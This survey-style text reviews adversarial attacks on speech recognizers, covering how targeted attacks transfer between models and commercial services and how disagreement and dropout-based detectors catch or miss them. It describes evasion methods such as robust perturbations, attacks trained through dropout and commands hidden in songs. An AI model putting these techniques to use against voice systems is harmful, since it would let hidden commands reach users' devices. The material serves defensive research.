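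The researchers built a recognizer with about 250,000 adjustable weights to identify the spoken digits one to nine in one-second clips. Like DeepSpeech, it extracted mel features, passed them through a recurrent network (one that carries information forward from earlier frames) and output a character for each frame. They trained five copies with identical settings, including the seed, and attacked each copy with every wrong digit as the target. They did not limit the loudness of the perturbation and saved only examples with a confidence above 0.99. Of the 4,050 examples, an average of 42% transferred to the other copies.

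The researchers then changed one part at a time, trained five new copies and repeated the attack:

| Recognizer | Transfer rate |
|---|---|
| Original digit recognizer | 42% |
| Images of handwritten digits as input instead of audio | 19% |
| Trainable layers instead of fixed mel features | 60% |
| Convolutional layer instead of the recurrent network | 88% |
| One label for the whole clip instead of a character per frame | 99% |
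| 30 words instead of nine | 19% |
| Sequences of four digits instead of one | 4% |

The type of output had the largest effect. When the recognizer gave each clip a single label, almost every attack transferred, as with the image classifiers tested for comparison. This suggests that speech attacks transfer poorly because the recognizer has to output a whole sequence correctly, not because its input is sound. The result for handwritten digits fits this explanation, since transfer became harder when the input was switched to images and the rest of the recognizer stayed the same.

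The rate for four digits may be low because every digit has to transfer. If each digit transfers 42% of the time, independently of the others, all four will transfer about 0.42⁴ = 3% of the time, which is close to the observed 4%. By the same reasoning, long target texts should almost never transfer in full, though parts of them might. A detector that compares whole transcripts would usually flag an attack that transfers only in part, but an attack that transfers most of its words could make the transcripts similar enough to pass.

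The effect of recurrence is less clear. Replacing the recurrent network more than doubled the transfer rate in the digit recognizer. But when the researchers trained several copies of wav2letter, a larger recognizer without recurrence, on LibriSpeech, none of the attacks transferred. Recurrence may therefore matter only when the vocabulary is small and the outputs are short. The copies with a 30-word vocabulary also agreed less often on clean recordings (87%, compared with 92% for the original), but the researchers consider this difference too small to explain the whole drop in transfer.

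The study shows what affects transfer between copies of one very small recognizer. Applying its results to full-sized recognizers is an extrapolation, since nothing the researchers changed in DeepSpeech affected transfer. They expected real recognizers to remain resistant because these cannot avoid large vocabularies and long outputs. This was too optimistic, as *Watch What You Pretrain For* (2022) reports targeted transfer between large recognizers with self-supervised pretraining.

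### Attacks that reached commercial services

CommanderSong had already produced an exception in 2018. Yuan and colleagues tested songs built to fool Kaldi on two products from iFlytek, a large Chinese speech recognition company. An online transcription service received the audio files directly, and a phone app picked up the songs from a loudspeaker.

| Command | Online service | Phone app |
|---|---|---|
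| Open the door | 100% | 100% |
| Good night | 100% | 100% |
| Airplane mode on | 66% | 0% |

This test used a version of the songs that Yuan and colleagues had designed to still work as an attack when played aloud. They added random noise to the song while optimizing the perturbation, so the perturbation had to keep working when the audio changed. The noise also led to a more audible perturbation. In a listening test, 65% of participants noticed something abnormal in such songs, although nobody identified any word of the hidden commands.

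Chen and colleagues, several of whom had worked on CommanderSong, used this result to challenge Abdullah and colleagues. They argued that the robustness of the adversarial features matters more for transfer than how similar the recognizers are. They believed the examples in the earlier survey had overfitted to one DeepSpeech model, relying on peculiarities that no other model shared.

To test this, they ran Carlini and Wagner's attack on DeepSpeech 0.1.0 but added two steps to make the result more robust. They included noise during the optimization and restricted the perturbation to frequencies between 200 and 4,000 Hz. The host audio was a two-second clip of a song. For each of ten commands, they ran the attack for 1,500 steps and saved a version every ten steps, for a total of 150. Then they gave the versions that fooled DeepSpeech 0.1.0 to later DeepSpeech versions and to Microsoft's commercial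 service. Five commands transferred:

| Target text | Versions that fooled DeepSpeech 0.1.0 | Also fooled DeepSpeech 0.2.0 | Also fooled Microsoft | Signal-to-noise ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where is my car | 141 | 140 | 120 | 4.9 to 12.2 dB |
| How is the weather | 78 | 13 | 75 | 5.1 to 6.2 dB |
| Open the front door | 59 | 10 | 13 | 5.3 to 8.5 dB |
| Open the website | 69 | 0 | 30 | 3.9 to 7.3 dB |
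| Turn off the light | 92 | 0 | 87 | 4.9 to 9.3 dB |

For the other five commands, only fragments were recognized, such as "bluetooth" instead of "connect bluetooth". Chen and colleagues also used a different method to build examples on Kaldi for "open YouTube" and "navigate to my house", and these fooled Google's and Microsoft's services.

Chen and colleagues scored generously, counting a success if the target text appeared anywhere among DeepSpeech's ten most likely transcripts or Microsoft's five. A voice assistant acts on one transcript, and a detector like MVP-EARS compares only one from each recognizer, so some of these successes would not have fooled a voice assistant or such a detector. However, Abdullah and colleagues had also looked for the target text among the ten most likely transcripts and never found it, so generous scoring does not explain the difference between the two studies.

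The perturbations were also loud, with between 6% and 41% of the song's power at these signal-to-noise ratios. The 30 dB limit that Olivier and Raj later set for attacks on Whisper allows only 0.1%. Chen and colleagues showed that targeted transfer to a commercial service is possible, but their perturbations were louder than those in the experiments where transfer failed.

### Fragile examples or different recognizers

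Abdullah and colleagues suspected that iFlytek had fine-tuned the same Kaldi model for its products. If so, the attack transferred only between closely related models. *Towards the Transferable Audio Adversarial Attack via Ensemble Methods* (2023) names Microsoft and Xiaomi among the companies that use Kaldi, but Kaldi is a toolkit, and two companies can use it to train entirely different models. Zeng and colleagues also found that changing one setting in Kaldi stopped the CommanderSong attack, so a shared origin would not guarantee transfer. A shared origin in Kaldi also can't explain the attacks that transferred from DeepSpeech to Microsoft, because DeepSpeech is not built on Kaldi.

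The results for "turn off the light" are the best evidence for Chen and colleagues' view. The attack fooled Microsoft's service with 87 of 92 versions, but it never fooled DeepSpeech 0.2.0, a later release of the recognizer it was built on. If similarity between recognizers were the main factor, the attack should have worked better on DeepSpeech 0.2.0 than on Microsoft's service. The failed transfer between identically trained models also supports their view.

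Some of Abdullah and colleagues' results also suggest that fragile examples are the problem. In the easy test, louder examples transferred about six times as often as faint ones when the target was the second most likely transcript. In the digit recognizer without fixed mel features, the transfer rate fell from 65% after 50 attack steps to 57% after 500, which the researchers attributed to overfitting. A model can be confident for reasons that apply only to its own weights, so the attacked model's very high confidence in all of the roughly 240,000 examples from projected gradient descent does not show that they were robust. Adding noise during the attack is a harder test, because the perturbation has to keep working when the audio changes.

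Chen and colleagues suggest that an attack can overfit when a CTC recognizer accepts a word whose letters follow each other much faster than anyone could speak. Recognizers differ in how they match letters to frames, so another one may not recognize the word. Chen and colleagues found that song clips of one or two seconds gave letter timings closer to those of synthetic speech than four-second clips did, and two-second clips transferred best.

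CommanderSong also suggests that a robust perturbation may transfer because it contains some of the features of real speech, which every recognizer learns to detect. The more noise Yuan and colleagues added during the attack, the more closely the resulting song resembled a recording of the spoken command. When they used silence instead of a song, anyone could recognize the command in the result. The perturbation isn't simply a quiet recording of the command, though, because it didn't work when they played it without the song.

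The fragility of the adversarial examples therefore explains the results better than differences between recognizers do, but the evidence is limited. Chen and colleagues' main experiment produced transfer for five commands, and the hundreds of successful versions are snapshots from those few attack runs. Their attacks were also louder than the earlier ones, used noise during optimization, and hid commands in music instead of speech. Music may make transfer easier because it doesn't contain a clearly spoken sentence that the other recognizer could output instead. Separating these effects would require repeating the test on the nine DeepSpeech models with the noise added but the loudness and speech recordings unchanged.

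The two explanations also lead to different advice on choosing an auxiliary recognizer. If differences between recognizers prevent transfer, the operator should pick the most different one. If the fragility of the attacks prevents it, almost any accurate recognizer will catch faint attacks, but even a very different one may miss a robust attack. DeepSpeech 0.2.0 would have caught every "turn off the light" example that fooled Microsoft's service. This fits the high accuracy of MVP-EARS with DeepSpeech 0.1.1 as its only auxiliary, but one command is too little evidence to recommend an almost identical recognizer.

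Disagreement detectors are also weak against signal-processing attacks, which exploit the feature extraction that many recognizers share. Abdullah and colleagues describe attacks of this kind that make a command sound like noise to people, while recognizers still output the command. These attacks transfer between recognizers, so the target and auxiliary transcripts can agree, leaving no disagreement to flag. However, the noise is audible, so the attacker can't hide it in an ordinary recording.

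Most of these early experiments used DeepSpeech or Kaldi. *Recent improvements of ASR models in the face of adversarial attacks* (2022) criticizes attack research in general for testing the same few recognizers while the field moved on to transformers and self-supervised pretraining. Targeted transfer is still difficult. *Boosting the Transferability of Audio Adversarial Examples with Acoustic Representation Optimization* (Jin, Su and colleagues, 2025) describes a lack of transfer as the usual result and attributes it to most attacks being built on a single model.

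Several newer transfer attacks avoid the problem by not aiming for a chosen transcript. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026) builds its attack on a public recognizer and tries to cause as many errors as possible on another. *Speech Tokenizers are Vulnerable* (2026) also aims only for incorrect transcripts, and *TransferBreaker* (2026), which studies transfer to fine-tuned recognizers, tests only untargeted attacks. Untargeted attacks can make a transcription service useless, but they are unlikely to get past a disagreement detector, because two recognizers would have to make nearly the same mistakes.

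## Self-supervised recognizers, between which targeted attacks do transfer

In 2022, researchers found that targeted attacks transfer between some recognizers with self-supervised pretraining, such as wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT. These two have almost the same architecture. Convolutional layers process the raw waveform, a transformer combines information from the whole recording, and the network outputs letters using CTC. During pretraining, the network predicts hidden parts of unlabeled recordings from the surrounding sound. For each hidden part, wav2vec 2.0 picks the correct representation from several candidates, while HuBERT predicts which group of similar sounds the part belongs to. Developers then fine-tune the network on transcribed speech.

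The first signs of this transfer came when Olivier and Raj compared seven recognizers in *Recent improvements of ASR models in the face of adversarial attacks*. They ran Carlini and Wagner's attack on one recognizer, gave the resulting audio to another and measured the second one's word error rate relative to the target text. A rate of 0% means the attack transferred completely, and rates near or above 100% mean it didn't transfer.

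| Attack built on | Tested on | Word error rate relative to the target text |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network with CTC | Encoder-decoder that shares its encoder | 86% |
| Transformer with CTC | Recurrent encoder-decoder | 96% |
| Recurrent network with CTC | Transformer encoder-decoder | 108% |
| wav2vec 2.0 Base, fine-tuned on 960 hours | The same base model, fine-tuned on 100 hours | 48% |
| wav2vec 2.0 Base, fine-tuned on 100 hours | The same base model, fine-tuned on 960 hours | 61% |
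| wav2vec 2.0 Large | wav2vec 2.0 Base | 63% |
| wav2vec 2.0 Base | wav2vec 2.0 Large | 91% |

The two fine-tuned versions of wav2vec 2.0 Base started from the same weights, which could explain why attacks partly transferred between them. The Large model has different weights, yet attacks built on it transferred to Base about as well. Attacks built on Base barely transferred to Large.

### A test on 15 recognizers

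In *Watch What You Pretrain For*, Olivier, Abdullah and Raj then designed an attack specifically to transfer. They took 85 LibriSpeech recordings of three to seven seconds and gave each a target sentence of similar length, such as "he had hardly the strength to stammer". For each recording, they computed one perturbation that lowered the sum of the CTC losses of two source models, wav2vec 2.0 Large and HuBERT Large. The signal-to-noise ratio averaged 30 dB.

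The researchers took two further steps to keep the perturbation from overfitting to the source models. They left on dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network, so each step of the attack optimized the perturbation against a slightly different network. They also used a third recognizer, Data2Vec Base, to decide when to stop, keeping the version of the perturbation with the lowest loss on that model.

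They measured targeted success by word:

$$\text{targeted success} = \max\bigl(1 - \text{WER}(f(x+\delta),\, t),\; 0\bigr)$$

WER is the word error rate, *f*(*x* + δ) is the transcript of the perturbed recording, and *t* is the target text. A score of 80% therefore means that about one word in five was wrong, not that 80% of attacks produced the exact target text. Untargeted success is the word error rate relative to what the speaker said, capped at 100%.

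| Recognizer | Audio used for pretraining | Word error rate on clean speech | Targeted success | Untargeted success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0 Large (source) | Libri-Light | 2.0% | 88.0% | 100% |
| HuBERT Large (source) | Libri-Light | 1.9% | 87.2% | 100% |
| Data2Vec Base (stopping rule) | LibriSpeech | 2.5% | 63.4% | 100% |
| HuBERT XLarge | Libri-Light | 1.8% | 80.9% | 100% |
| Data2Vec Large | LibriSpeech | 1.9% | 66.0% | 100% |
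| Four other recognizers | LibriSpeech | 2.3% to 3.5% | 50.4% to 55.7% | 100% |
| WavLM Base | Libri-Light, VoxPopuli, GigaSpeech | 2.9% | 21.7% | 100% |
| wav2vec 2.0 Large | Common Voice | 7.7% | 19.7% | 100% |
| M-CTC Large | None | 21.7% | 7.5% | 76.4% |
| Speech2Text | None | 3.5% | 7.3% | 63.3% |
| SpeechBrain Transformer | None | 2.3% | 6.5% | 90.6% |
| SpeechBrain CRDNN | None | 2.9% | 5.9% | 86.4% |

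The attack transferred best to HuBERT XLarge, a larger version of one of the source models. The four recognizers without self-supervised pretraining made many errors, but their transcripts contained almost none of the target text. The few matches were probably common words that appeared by chance. When the researchers raised the noise to 22 dB, targeted success fell to between 1% and 4% on these four recognizers but rose to 95.5% on HuBERT XLarge.

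Attacks may have transferred less well to the model pretrained on Common Voice, which scored near 20%, because its pretraining audio differed from that of the source models. This doesn't explain WavLM's similar score as well, because WavLM's pretraining data included Libri-Light, the large collection that both source models used. WavLM also learned to remove noise during pretraining, which may have made it less sensitive to the perturbation.

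Language models account for part of the attacks' success. Many of the recognizers used one to choose between similar transcripts. Language models favor ordinary English, as in the target sentences, so they often corrected a transcript that was already close to the target. Without a language model, targeted success on HuBERT XLarge dropped from 80.9% to 63.9%, and on the other recognizers tested this way it dropped by 8 to 12 percentage points.

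### Isolating the effect of pretraining

The recognizers in this test differed in more than their pretraining, so the researchers also compared several versions of wav2vec 2.0. Some had self-supervised pretraining on 960 or 60,000 hours of audio, and the researchers trained two others from scratch on the 960 hours of transcribed LibriSpeech. For this comparison, they used a simpler attack, with one source model and 1,000 steps instead of 10,000, and scored letters instead of words. Two unrelated sentences can score up to about 20% this way, so only higher scores indicate transfer.

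| Attack built on | Tested on | Targeted success by letter |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model, fine-tuned on 960 hours | Separately pretrained model | 25% to 47% |
| Pretrained model, fine-tuned on 960 hours | Model trained from scratch | 7% to 11% |
| Model trained from scratch | Pretrained model | 2% to 4% |
| Model trained from scratch | The other model trained from scratch | 19% and 23% |

The models trained from scratch had the same architecture and learned from the same LibriSpeech recordings, so sharing an architecture and training data is not enough to make attacks transfer. But these models were also less accurate, with word error rates of 9.1% and 11.3%. To check whether accuracy mattered, the researchers included a pretrained model fine-tuned on only ten hours of speech, which had an error rate of 11.1%. Attacks built on the two Large pretrained models scored about 43% on it, but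 only 7% and 11% on the model trained from scratch that had an error rate of 11.3%. This is good evidence that pretraining makes a recognizer easier to fool with attacks built on another recognizer.

Olivier, Abdullah and Raj conclude that the source model also needs pretraining, but the evidence for this is weaker. Attacks built on the ten-hour model, which was pretrained but inaccurate, scored only 13% and 6% on the two Large models. The models trained from scratch may therefore have been poor sources partly because they were inaccurate.

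Scoring by letter also makes the attacks look more dangerous than they were. The attacks between separately pretrained versions of wav2vec 2.0 scored between 0% and 11% by word. A disagreement detector would probably catch most of them, because the second recognizer's transcript would be garbled. The most successful pair in a wider comparison, HuBERT Large and HuBERT XLarge, scored 55% by word, well below the 80.9% that the attack with two source models achieved.

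Dropout also mattered. The researchers tracked the loss for one recording during the attack. Without dropout, the loss fell faster on the source model but stayed much higher on another pretrained recognizer. This fits Chen and colleagues' overfitting explanation, but even with dropout, the loss remained high on a recognizer without pretraining. The attack needed both a robust perturbation and a recognizer similar enough to the source, so the earlier explanation based on fragile examples is incomplete.

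Pretraining also doesn't guarantee that every kind of attack transfers. *Hearing the Unspoken* trained a generator on wav2vec 2.0 Large, whose perturbations raised HuBERT Large's word error rate from about 2% to an average of 11.3%. In the opposite direction, the average was 8.4%. The 2022 attack made both recognizers' transcripts completely wrong, but it used both as source models.

### Why pretraining might help attacks transfer

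Olivier, Abdullah and Raj first argue that an attack becomes harder to transfer as its target becomes more specific. An attack on a classifier for CIFAR10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, has only ten possible target labels. An attack on a speech recognizer with a vocabulary of 170,000 words has about 10²⁶ possible five-word targets.

The paper tests this argument on images by making the CIFAR10 task more specific. The attack had to control the order of the *k* most likely classes, not just the top one. For example, the network might have to rank car first, bird second and frog third for an image of an airplane. On the network used to build the attack, more than 95% of the positions were correct. On a second network, the rate was above 30% for *k* = 1 but fell toward 10%, the level of chance, as *k* increased.

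They also made a speech attack less specific, so that it only had to add the word "But" to the beginning of the transcript. They trained five small recognizers that differed only in their random seed. The attack transferred between them 18% of the time on average, and 11% to 28% of the time for individual pairs. Abdullah and colleagues had found no transfer when the target was an unrelated command.

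These tests support the idea that harder targets transfer less often, but the number of possible sentences is a poor measure of difficulty. Abdullah and colleagues' louder examples often transferred when the target was a model's second most likely transcript, even though the number of possible sentences was the same. Difficulty seems to depend on how much the attack has to change the transcript. The word "but" is also easy to add, since seven of the 100 recordings first chosen for the test already began with it.

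The second argument draws on research on image classifiers, which suggests that adversarial perturbations exploit faint but real patterns in the training data, and that an attack transfers if both networks have learned the same patterns. An attack that makes a recognizer output a long sentence presumably needs many of these patterns, so two recognizers must share many of them for the attack to transfer.

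Speech is redundant enough that people can follow it even when most of the frequencies are missing. Two recognizers can therefore learn to transcribe accurately while relying on different features. Self-supervised pretraining is more demanding because the network has to predict the audio itself, including details that transcription doesn't need. Networks trained this way should learn more of the available features and therefore have more of them in common.

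The researchers considered the overlap too difficult to measure, so this remains a hypothesis. In one result that fits it, attacks made using wav2vec 2.0 transferred better to four of five other recognizers when the model was pretrained on 60,000 hours of audio rather than 960.

### Short commands that fool commercial services

Later work achieved targeted transfer without relying on wav2vec 2.0 or its relatives. In *Zero-Query Adversarial Attack on Black-box Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) hid ten short commands in songs. They built their attack, ZQ-Attack, on four small open recognizers, two convolutional and two transformer-based, without querying the systems under test.

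| Tested on | Commands that worked | Average signal-to-noise ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Online services from Microsoft, Tencent, Alibaba and OpenAI | 10 of 10 on each | 21.9 dB |
| 16 open recognizers, including four sizes of Whisper | 10 of 10 on each | 19.7 dB |
| Siri and Alexa, with the song played from a nearby speaker | 10 of 10 on each | 15.8 dB |

All ten commands also worked on Whisper large-v3, and another 20 worked on all four online services. Carlini and Wagner's attack failed for every command on every service.

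The perfect scores overstate how often a single adversarial example works. Fang and colleagues required the transcript to match the command exactly, but they counted a command as successful if at least one of several examples worked. An attacker who can't query the system wouldn't know which example to use. On Siri and Alexa, an average of 6.6 out of ten examples worked when each was played up to three times. On the open recognizers, the average share of examples that transferred ranged from 16% to 99%.

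The method also adds the command itself to the audio, unlike attacks that add noise to make the recognizer output a sentence that isn't there. The perturbation starts as quiet synthetic speech of the command, which the optimization then makes harder to notice. In a listening test with 38 people, participants using headphones reported background speech in 46% of the altered songs and identified 23% of the commands after a second hearing. Through a laptop speaker, they reported speech in 15% and identified 4%, although most of the songs still sounded noisy to them.

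The attack may transfer so widely because it starts with speech, as the CommanderSong results had already suggested. *Muting Whisper* instead targets something with no natural sound, the special token that ends a transcript. A short clip that imitates this token silences Whisper. Each model has its own internal representation of the token, and the clip did not transfer between Whisper models of different sizes.

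ZQ-Attack is a serious problem for disagreement detectors. When Fang and colleagues tested it against MVP-EARS with two, three and four recognizers, all ten commands still got through on every online service. A command again counted as successful if one example worked, so MVP-EARS may have caught many individual examples. But ZQ-Attack shows that short commands in music can fool every auxiliary, a case Zeng and colleagues left out of their simulation.

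### Choosing an auxiliary recognizer

Suppose an operator uses wav2vec 2.0 Large as the target recognizer and can check its output with either HuBERT XLarge or the SpeechBrain CRDNN, which has convolutional and recurrent layers. HuBERT XLarge is slightly more accurate on clean speech, with a word error rate of 1.8% compared with 2.9%. But the attack from *Watch What You Pretrain For* also makes HuBERT XLarge output most of the target text.

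MVP-EARS would miss many of these attacks even if HuBERT XLarge got a word wrong. For example, if the target recognizer outputs "he had hardly the strength to stammer" and the auxiliary outputs "he had hardly the strength to stand", the Jaro-Winkler score on plain letters is 0.97, well above the detector's thresholds.

The CRDNN would be a much better auxiliary for detecting this attack, because its transcript had almost no words in common with the target text. That difference is enough for detection, even if the attack makes the auxiliary's transcript wrong. The perturbation did affect the CRDNN badly, with an untargeted success of 86%, so its transcript could not usefully replace the target recognizer's.

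It still has to be accurate on clean speech. M-CTC also resisted the targeted attack, but its word error rate of 21.7% would probably cause many false alarms, as Kaldi's errors did for Zeng and colleagues. An operator can avoid self-supervised pretraining by using the CRDNN or the SpeechBrain Transformer, and would lose little accuracy, at least on audiobooks.

Fine-tuning the auxiliary recognizer from the same public model as the target is risky. *TransferBreaker* reports that untargeted attacks built only on the public base models raised the average word error rate of their fine-tuned versions from 16.4% to 92.6%. The weakness persisted in models fine-tuned on up to 1,000 hours of speech. Two recognizers that make unrelated errors would still disagree, but Whisper sometimes outputs a fluent stock phrase, such as a subtitle credit, under such attacks. Two recognizers fine-tuned from Whisper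 could output the same phrase, and the detector would then find no disagreement.

Including attacks on the base model in the training data can make a fine-tuned recognizer more resistant. In *TransferBreaker*, this method reduced the average word error rate under attack from 92.6% to 27.8%. It was tested only on untargeted attacks, so it is uncertain how well it works against attacks that aim for a chosen command.

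Using Whisper to check wav2vec 2.0 avoids pairing two similar recognizers, but Whisper is vulnerable to ZQ-Attack, which worked for all ten commands on every Whisper model tested. Fang and colleagues also found that more accurate recognizers tended to be easier to fool. They suggest that better recognizers pick up faint perturbations more easily, which would make sense if the perturbation contains quiet speech. This creates a tradeoff between accuracy on clean speech and resistance to the attack. The pattern is uncertain, though, because the comparison includes only four sizes of Whisper, and some of the other recognizers closely resemble the source models.

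Choosing an auxiliary without self-supervised pretraining helps mainly when the attacker doesn't know about it. An attacker who has its weights can add its loss to the total that the attack minimizes, as Olivier, Abdullah and Raj did with their two source models. A recurrent auxiliary may make this harder. In *Recent improvements of ASR models in the face of adversarial attacks*, the attack with full access to a recurrent encoder-decoder produced the target text for only 66% of recordings, at a signal-to-noise ratio of 14 dB. On wav2vec 2.0, it succeeded every time with much fainter noise, at 32 to 35 dB.

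## Dropout at test time: how much one recognizer's transcripts vary

An operator who doesn't want to run a second recognizer can run the first one several times, altering it slightly each time, and check whether the transcript stays the same. Dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off part of a neural network, is a convenient way to do this because many recognizers already have it built in.

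With a dropout rate of 0.1, each unit in a layer has a 10% chance of being off at each training step. In a layer of 2,000 units, about 200 are off, a different set each time. Because any unit may be off, the network learns to spread its computation over many of them. Developers normally turn dropout off after training. All the units then contribute, and the network scales their signals to keep the total at its training level. If the operator leaves dropout on, the same recording can give a different transcript on every run.

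### Why an attack may be less stable than speech

A recognizer trained with dropout has learned to transcribe speech with some of its units turned off. The usual attack builds its perturbation by following the gradient of one fixed network, so the perturbation may depend on an exact combination of units and stop working when a tenth of them are off.

The attack also has only a small margin, because Carlini and Wagner's improved loss stops widening the target token's lead once it is slightly ahead. Park and colleagues measured this margin in DeepSpeech on 50 clean recordings and 50 adversarial examples. The gap between the highest logit (a token's raw score) and the next ones was mostly around 4 to 6 in attacked audio. In clean speech it varied more and was often larger, up to about 10.

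Using dropout to detect attacks comes from image recognition. *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts* (2017) treats dropout as an approximation to Bayesian inference, which gives a network a range of plausible weights instead of one fixed set. It ran a handwritten-digit classifier 50 times per image with a dropout rate of 0.5 and measured how much the outputs varied. The amount of variation differed clearly between adversarial and clean images. It also differed between adversarial images and images with an equal amount of random noise, so degradation alone did not explain the difference.

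Two groups brought the method to speech recognition in 2020. Däubener, Schönherr and colleagues used dropout as one of several measures of uncertainty in hybrid recognizers (*Detecting Adversarial Examples for Speech Recognition via Uncertainty Quantification*). Jayashankar, Le Roux and Moulin built a detector that uses only the transcripts from DeepSpeech, an end-to-end recognizer (*Detecting Audio Attacks on ASR Systems with Dropout Uncertainty*).

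### From 50 transcripts to a verdict

Jayashankar and colleagues' detector works as follows.

1. Run the recognizer on the recording 50 times with dropout on, which gives 50 transcripts.
2. Compute the edit distance between every two transcripts. This is the smallest number of characters that someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one into the other.
3. Find the medoid, the transcript with the smallest total distance to all the others.
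4. Make a histogram of the distances from the medoid to the transcripts.
5. Summarize the histogram by its first four moments, and give these four numbers to a linear SVM, which labels the recording as clean or adversarial.

Transcripts can't be averaged like numbers, so the medoid is used instead, which is always a transcript that the recognizer produced. With 50 transcripts there are 1,225 pairs to compare, but the strings are short, so this takes little time relative to running the network.

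The *k*-th moment is the average of the distances raised to the power *k*:

$$m_k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} d_i^{\,k}$$

Here *n* is the number of transcripts and $d_i$ is the distance from the medoid to transcript *i*. Suppose that five runs on a clean recording give these results:

| Transcript | Distance from "unlock phone" |
|---|---|
| unlock phone | 0 |
| unlock phone | 0 |
| unlock phones | 1 |
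| unlock fone | 2 |
| a lock phone | 2 |

The medoid is "unlock phone", whose distances add up to 5, compared with 8 for "unlock phones" and 11 for each of the last two. The first moment, or mean, is 5/5 = 1. The second is (0 + 0 + 1 + 4 + 4)/5 = 1.8, the third is 3.4 and the fourth is 6.6.

If an attacked recording gives the distances 0, 4, 6, 9 and 11, the mean is 6, the second moment is 50.8 and the fourth is about 4,551. Higher moments grow much faster when a few transcripts are far from the rest, so they help the SVM distinguish a recording whose transcripts all vary a little from one whose transcript occasionally changes drastically.

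These distances are raw character counts, which could be a problem for long recordings. The recognizer has more chances to make small mistakes on a clean sentence of 60 characters than on one of 12, so the moments of its distances will tend to be larger for the longer sentence. Dividing by the length of the transcript would correct for this.

### Comparing characters or probabilities

The image detector skipped the step of turning outputs into labels and worked with the probabilities directly. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) gives its score as

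$$U(x) = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L} \|F_i(x)\|^2 - \left\|\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L} F_i(x)\right\|^2$$

where $F_i(x)$ is the list of class probabilities from run *i* and *L* is the number of runs. The score is the variance of each class's probability, added up over the classes. If every run gives the same probabilities, it is 0. If one run is certain of the first of two classes and another is certain of the second, it is 0.5.

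A probability-level score is more sensitive than edit distance, which changes only when a character in the transcript does. If the probability of the most likely letter falls from 0.9 to 0.6 when dropout turns off some units, the variance rises but the transcript stays the same. With a CTC recognizer, this sensitivity can be misleading. One run may produce the frame sequence *aab* and another *abb*, with very different probabilities in the middle frame, but both reduce to "ab". Edit distance ignores such shifts in timing, and it also works for recognizers whose outputs differ in length from run to run.

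### Accuracy on several kinds of attack

Jayashankar and colleagues tested the detector on DeepSpeech with 500 clips from Common Voice and a dropout rate of 0.1. They also tried other attacks and other audio:

| Test | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Standard optimized attack | 96.5% |
| Attack trained through dropout | 88.5% |
| Attack designed to survive noise reduction | 88.5% |
| Imperceptible attack, which uses frequency masking | 92.0% |
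| Urban sounds | 93.9% |

The detector was most accurate on the standard attack, but still fell short of the 99.56% that MVP-EARS reached with DeepSpeech 0.1.1 as its only auxiliary recognizer. The comparison is rough because the two figures come from different recordings. If the detector misclassified clean recordings as often as attacked ones, it would raise about 35,000 false alarms per million clean recordings.

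The error rate on the noise-reduction attack was more than three times that on the standard attack. This may be because a perturbation that still works when the audio changes also works when the network changes slightly. The same robustness seems to help attacks transfer between recognizers. An attacker who aims for robustness may therefore get past both disagreement and dropout detectors without designing the attack for either.

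Unclear speech should be another source of errors. A person who mumbles or talks over a television gives the recognizer weaker evidence for each letter, so removing units can more easily change the transcript. Park and colleagues' logit measurements support this. They calculated how likely a fixed amount of noise was to displace the highest-scoring token. For clean audio, the probability was 2% with the original files and up to 24% when they were played through a loudspeaker and recorded again. For attacked audio, it was 40% to 45%. Ordinary room acoustics therefore closed about half of the difference between clean and attacked audio.

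### Attacks trained through dropout

An attacker who knows about the detector can leave dropout on while computing the perturbation, which then has to work on most of the random versions of the network:

$$\min_\delta \; \|\delta\|_2^2 + c \cdot \mathbb{E}_r\left[\text{CTC-Loss}(f_r(x+\delta),\, t)\right]$$

Here $f_r$ is the recognizer with one random set of units switched off, and $\mathbb{E}_r$ is the average over all such sets. In practice the attacker estimates this average from the few sets drawn at each step.

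Jayashankar and colleagues report that such an attack is nearly impossible to compute at a dropout rate of 0.1. For the attack in the table they used 0.05 and kept the detector at 0.1, so the detector dropped about twice as many units as the perturbation had been trained for. They also trained the classifier on examples of this attack, and a classifier trained without them might detect fewer. An attack trained at the detector's rate would be harder to catch, if someone managed to build it. The 88.5% is therefore closer to a best case for the defender than to a worst case.

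The claim that nobody can build such an attack rests on one attack objective and one recognizer, and later results are evidence against it as a general rule. *Watch What You Pretrain For* used seven versions of wav2vec 2.0 as source models for its attacks, keeping the dropout rate each had used in training, typically 0.1. After 1,000 steps, the transcripts from six of the models each matched the target text on more than 96% of letters, and those from the seventh matched on 67%. Two of the six had no self-supervised pretraining, so the attack doesn't depend on it.

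Dropout still slowed the attack on the source model, and the paper suggests that earlier attacks succeeded with fainter noise because they left dropout off. The paper didn't run a dropout detector. Audio that is transcribed as the target text once could still get a different transcript on another run, and nobody has reported how much the transcripts of these examples would vary over 50 runs. The paper shows that gradient descent can find audio that produces the target text with a dropout rate of about 0.1, but one paper doesn't show that attackers usually work this way.

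Part of the difference may come from the recognizers, since DeepSpeech is a recurrent network and wav2vec 2.0 is mainly a transformer. *Recent improvements of ASR models in the face of adversarial attacks* ran the same targeted attack, without varying its settings, on two CTC recognizers trained on the same data. The attack succeeded on 91% of recordings against the recurrent recognizer, at a signal-to-noise ratio of 23 dB, and on all of them against the transformer with far less noise, at 40 dB. If recurrent networks are harder to attack even without dropout, an attack's failure on DeepSpeech with dropout is weak evidence that it would fail on newer designs.

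The choice of attack procedure also matters. Carlini and Wagner's attack lowers the permitted loudness after each success, while *Watch What You Pretrain For* kept the limit fixed. An attack that fails with one loss function may also work with another. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* reports that, on images, an attack that included the detector's score in its loss failed, with 60% of examples still detected, but averaging the ordinary loss over several random networks succeeded 98% of the time.

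### The cost of 50 runs

Jayashankar and colleagues give no timings, but the computation can be estimated. Feature extraction needs to run only once, because dropout doesn't affect it. Everything after the first layer with dropout has to run 50 times, and each of the 50 outputs has to be decoded. DeepSpeech 0.1.0 took 8.8 seconds per recording on Zeng and colleagues' computer, so 50 runs one after another would take more than seven minutes. A modern graphics card can process many copies in parallel, which shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total computation. MVP-EARS with three auxiliary recognizers needs only about four times the computation of a single recognizer.

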